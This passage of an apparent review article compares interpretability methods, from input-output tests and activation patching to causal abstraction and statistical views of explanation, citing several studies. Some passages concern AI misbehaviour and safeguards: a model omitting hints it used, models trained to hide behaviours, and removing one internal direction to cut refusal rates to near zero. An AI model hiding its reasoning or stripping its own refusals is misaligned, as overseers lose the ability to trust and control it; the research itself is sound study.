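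If a model writes that it relied on a user's suggestion, that is a good reason to investigate the suggestion's influence. The lack of a mention is little evidence that the suggestion had no influence, because about three quarters of the time Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out hints it had used. Removing the suggestion and asking again is a better way to find out whether it mattered.

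## What the different interventions can and cannot show

Deleting a user's suggestion from a prompt and asking again can show that the suggestion changed the answer, but not what the model did with it internally. The table compares what each of the five approaches can and cannot show, and its last column gives their results for the two example networks.

| Approach | What the researcher changes | What they measure | Access and computation | What a positive result supports | Typical error | Networks A and B |
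|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output effects | One or more inputs | Change in the output | Queries only; two runs for one effect, exponentially many for exact Shapley values | The input affects the output | Missing causes that can replace each other; using inputs that never occur | Same average effects: 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 |
| Actual causes | A set of inputs, holding others at their actual values | Whether this one output flips | Queries, plus a model of how the inputs depend on each other; up to 3ⁿ combinations | These facts made this output happen | Spurious causes from a wrong model of the inputs | Same causes among the inputs: {a, c} and {b, c} |
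| Internal interventions | Units or connections | Change in the output | The network's internals; one run per test, but twice as many combinations with each added unit | This part carries an effect | Missing parts that have backups; activating dormant parts | Different: copying one unit's value from the all-zeros run into the all-ones run flips only B |
| Causal abstraction | A part of the network and the matching variable in a small model | How often the two outputs agree | The network's internals, a hypothesis and often a trained search | The network follows the proposed logic on the tested interventions | A match so flexible that any logic fits | Different: only A passes all tests of "a AND b, then OR c" |
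| Explanation-prediction link | Weights, training or written reasoning | Whether explanation and prediction change together | Many trained networks for saliency maps; control of the text for written reasoning | The explanation depends on the network, or the answer on the reasoning | Penalising an explanation for tracking logic that the prediction doesn't reveal | Different gradients, same prediction |

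### Equal outputs, different logic

Ahmad and colleagues objected in 2023 that methods such as CXPlain measure only how inputs change the output and leave the network's internal structure a black box. Networks A and B, for example, share a truth table. Every input-output test returns a row of that table, so neither more tests nor a better formula for combining the results could tell the two networks apart.

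He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, extend this argument to noisy systems and to claims that are merely hard to test. They consider a researcher who wants to establish a claim about a system's mechanism, with at most a probability α of asserting it if it is false. The difficulty depends on the closest rival mechanism for which the claim is false. They define the information distance to that rival as

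D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(results of test a under θ, results of test a under θ′)

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ ranges over the rivals, and wₐ is the share of runs that use test a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence against the rival from one run. If D* is 0, the researcher's probability of establishing the claim is at most α, however many runs they make. If D* is positive, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim needs at least ln(1/α) / D* runs on average.

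Suppose the claim is that network A computes "a AND b" as an intermediate step. Network B is a rival. If the tests change only inputs, every KL term between the two networks is 0, so D* is 0. Once the researcher can copy the value of a hidden unit, a single run can tell the networks apart, because both are deterministic.

He and colleagues built a similar pair of networks with noise. One has four units with feedback loops, and the other is a chain without loops. For every input, both have the same output probabilities at the moment the researcher reads the output. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 runs, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four runs.

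They also compared ten versions of a small Pythia model whose training differed only in the random seed. The task was again to continue sentences like the one about Mary and John, and all ten versions were 91% to 99% accurate. In each version, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads that switched the answer more than 90% of the time when they replaced the heads' outputs with those from another sentence. Two versions needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining version, the smallest set they found had five heads.

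This is weaker evidence than the example networks provide. Equally accurate models can make different mistakes, so testing the ten versions on enough inputs might distinguish them, but it would not show which heads they use. Versions that use different numbers of heads may also run the same algorithm, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits can carry out the same mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

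Internal tests can take many runs. Suppose a researcher claims that some pair of heads switches the answer more than 90% of the time, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If the best pair's true rate is 92%, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,260 interventions. If it is 91%, the minimum is about 5,230. Halving the gap between the true rate and 90% roughly quadruples the minimum.

A common shortcut is to measure the rate on a fixed batch of prompts and treat the result as the true rate. When He and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. Using their own procedure, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about larger language models, with between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

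### When the inner logic adds nothing

A bank that uses a neural network to assess applications can test whether a different income would have changed a decision by changing only the income on the form, running the network again and comparing the two outputs. The answer is the same for any two networks with the same outputs, so even a complete account of their hidden units could not change it. To predict the effect of an actual rise in income, the bank also needs a causal model of the applicants, but it still doesn't need to examine the network's internals.

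Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation for language models. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, has another language model pick out unexpected behaviour, and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

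Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether looking inside a model helps predict the results of such edits. They gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the target model's behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal values and either describe them in words or list the active features. None of the tools improved the predictions.

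The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's outputs included a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. All three tools read internal values without changing them. The researchers excluded activation patching because using it would be close to running the experiment whose result the language model had to predict. The finding is therefore evidence against inferring causes from internal values alone, but the study did not test internal interventions.

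Looking inside a model can still help answer a question about its outputs when nobody can run the right input. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of asking whether a model behaved as it did because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt may also change much else in it, so there may be no clean comparison.

### Working from inputs and outputs alone

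Customers of a commercial model usually cannot see its weights or internal values, so they can study it only through pairs of inputs and outputs, which Barez and colleagues call behavioural interpretability. They can still measure the effects of inputs and concepts, and find actual causes and sufficient reasons. If the service lets them edit the model's written reasoning, they can also test whether that reasoning affects an answer.

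Changing the input can refute some proposals about a network's logic. For example, the input (1, 0, 0) refutes the proposal that network A computes "a OR c", because the network outputs 0 and "a OR c" would give 1. But no input can confirm that the network computes "a AND b" as an intermediate step.

Even when an output stays the same, the network may have computed it differently. For example, if a and b are 1 in network A and we change c from 1 to 0, the output stays at 1, but now only because of h1. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines this problem in image classifiers by testing whether a high score on an altered image comes from the same internal features as the original prediction, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

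A user can also ask the model for its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when this works better than looking inside it. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the copies also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third to give false ones, and a third to give none.

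The researchers showed a language model ten decisions made by one copy, usually along with the output of one tool, and had it work out the rule behind the decisions. A second language model applied this rule to new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the copy's decisions, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons learned | True reasons | False reasons |
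|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient for each fact | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching for each fact | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, using a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

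Asking for reasons gave the best result when the reasons were true and was slightly worse than not asking when they were false, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know in advance which case applies. Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, were the only internal tools that helped consistently. The gradient had an advantage because it was a more efficient way to answer an input-output question, not because it described the inner logic. The program in the last row did about as well as the gradient without any internal access, because it started from the correct assumption about the form of the rule.

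Internal access helped most when there were few decisions to learn from. With only three, relevance patching beat having no tool by about 10 points on the copies that gave false reasons or none, and the gap narrowed as the number of decisions grew. The main comparison did not include activation patching or tests of a proposed logic.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained to hide certain behaviours. The most successful tools for finding these behaviours used only prompts. Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained in one way, but made little difference for those trained in another.

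### When methods disagree about the same model

All the tools in these comparisons had the same target. Other studies use different interventions to answer different questions about one model. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) separates the effect of removing part of an input from the effect of patching an internal value.

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, combined Shapley values with patching on sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ___ to pass the exam". Llama 3 and Mistral had to fill the gap with "able" or "unable". Shapley values for the input words showed that "so", "yet" and the verb influenced the choice. The researchers then patched internal values at "so" or "yet" and at the last word. Patching changed the answer mainly in early and middle layers at "so" or "yet", and in later middle layers at the last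 word.

The results fit together. The Shapley values identify the words that matter, and patching shows roughly where the model uses them. But Bhattacharyya and Wein used the Shapley values to choose where to patch, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

Two internal measures can also rank the same parts very differently. *reward-lens* (2026) compares attribution with patching in a reward model, which scores the responses of other language models. Attribution measures how much a component adds directly to the final score, while patching also captures its influence through later components. The last three MLP layers ranked highest by attribution, but the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer ranked highest by patching. Both rankings can be right, because an early layer can affect the score through later layers even if it adds little directly.

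Sometimes a disagreement is simply an error. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching that doesn't run every patch. It estimates the effect as

(new value − old value) × slope of the output at the old value

which is accurate only if the output changes in a nearly straight line between the two values. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the approximation with real patching in two models that control robots. In one, GR00T N1.7, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.946. In the other, for one kind of altered input, the approximation predicted its largest positive effect where real patching found a negative one.

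### How much causal theory is necessary

*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 publications and finds three views of how causality and explainable AI are related. Some researchers criticise explainable AI for lacking causality. Others take a pragmatic view and use explanations to find causal hypotheses worth testing. A third group treats causality as the basis for explanation, and Carloni and colleagues prefer this view.

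Karimi takes this preferred view further than most. He reduces explainable AI to six questions:

- What explains the distribution of the data?
- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms function?
- Why does it make a specific decision?
- Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

He defines an answer as accurate and complete if it is exactly what the true structural causal model predicts. His sufficiency theorem is that anyone who has this model can answer all six questions. This follows directly because the equations and the probabilities of the outside factors together determine every observation, every result of an intervention and every counterfactual. His necessity theorem is that any model with a different equation, or different probabilities for the outside factors, gives a wrong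 answer to at least one question. For this second theorem, he assumes that no two different models give the same answers to all six.

Karimi's conclusion follows mostly from the definition and the assumption, but he denies that his argument is a tautology. He compares the true model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers can rarely compute but still use as a standard.

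The comparison is only partly convincing. We can count a classifier's mistakes without knowing the optimal classifier, but Karimi defines a mistaken explanation only by reference to the true model. For questions about interventions, he could have defined a correct answer as one that matches the result of carrying out the intervention, which researchers can check directly in a neural network.

The necessity theorem also applies only to the list of questions as a whole. Someone who mistook network B for network A would be wrong about its internal mechanisms, but right about every decision and how it would differ for another input. Answering the question about income on the form therefore does not require the true model.

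Sufficiency has a different weakness. A network is its own true causal model, so the theorem implies that its weights already contain a complete answer to how its mechanisms work. Karimi acknowledges that nobody can follow billions of units and recommends causal abstraction to make the model readable.

Karimi's case is strongest for advice about the real world. If a bank tells an applicant that more education would have secured the loan, the applicant will also be older by the time they finish a degree, and may earn more. Whether the advice works depends on all these changes, so the bank needs at least a partial causal model of the world. Karimi concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

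*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) defines an explanation as a rule that takes a function, a distribution of inputs and one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers. The explanation summarises the function much as an average summarises a set of data. Like any statistic, it is useful only if it has an interpretation, meaning a clear link to a question people want to ask.

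Counterfactual explanations pass this test because they answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt and colleagues argue that most importance scores fail it. Different methods are supposed to show which inputs are important, yet they give very different scores, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

This shows that "important" is ambiguous, but not that each score is meaningless. For example, marginal and causal Shapley values disagree about how much the season matters for bike rentals, but we can still state exactly what each one measures. It does follow from the argument that a paper introducing a method should name the specific questions the method answers.

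Under the statistical definition, any explanation that depends only on the function must be the same for networks A and B. In a footnote, Bordt and colleagues replace the function with the network's parameters to allow for methods that depend on how a network computes its function. They also extend their argument to the study of internal mechanisms, where researchers look for a statistic that suits one particular network but still have to say what question they are using it to answer.

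The statistical and causal views overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. Bordt and colleagues' best example, the counterfactual explanation, describes an intervention on the input, which is a causal idea but needs no causal model of the world. The main disagreement is over whether one standard can cover all explanations. Karimi proposes the true causal model as that standard, whereas Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic can capture an aim as broad as trust or understanding.

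A more practical standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both apply this standard, and it exposes tools that produce plausible descriptions but add no useful information. Yet if the only task is to predict outputs, an account of network B's logic gets a perfect score as an explanation of network A, because the two networks produce the same outputs. The mistake shows up only when someone changes the network itself.

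People change networks in practice. He and colleagues studied five language models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the models' internal values lowered the refusal rates to at most 1.4%. The original rates did not show that the safeguard depended on one direction, which a developer would want to know before releasing the weights.
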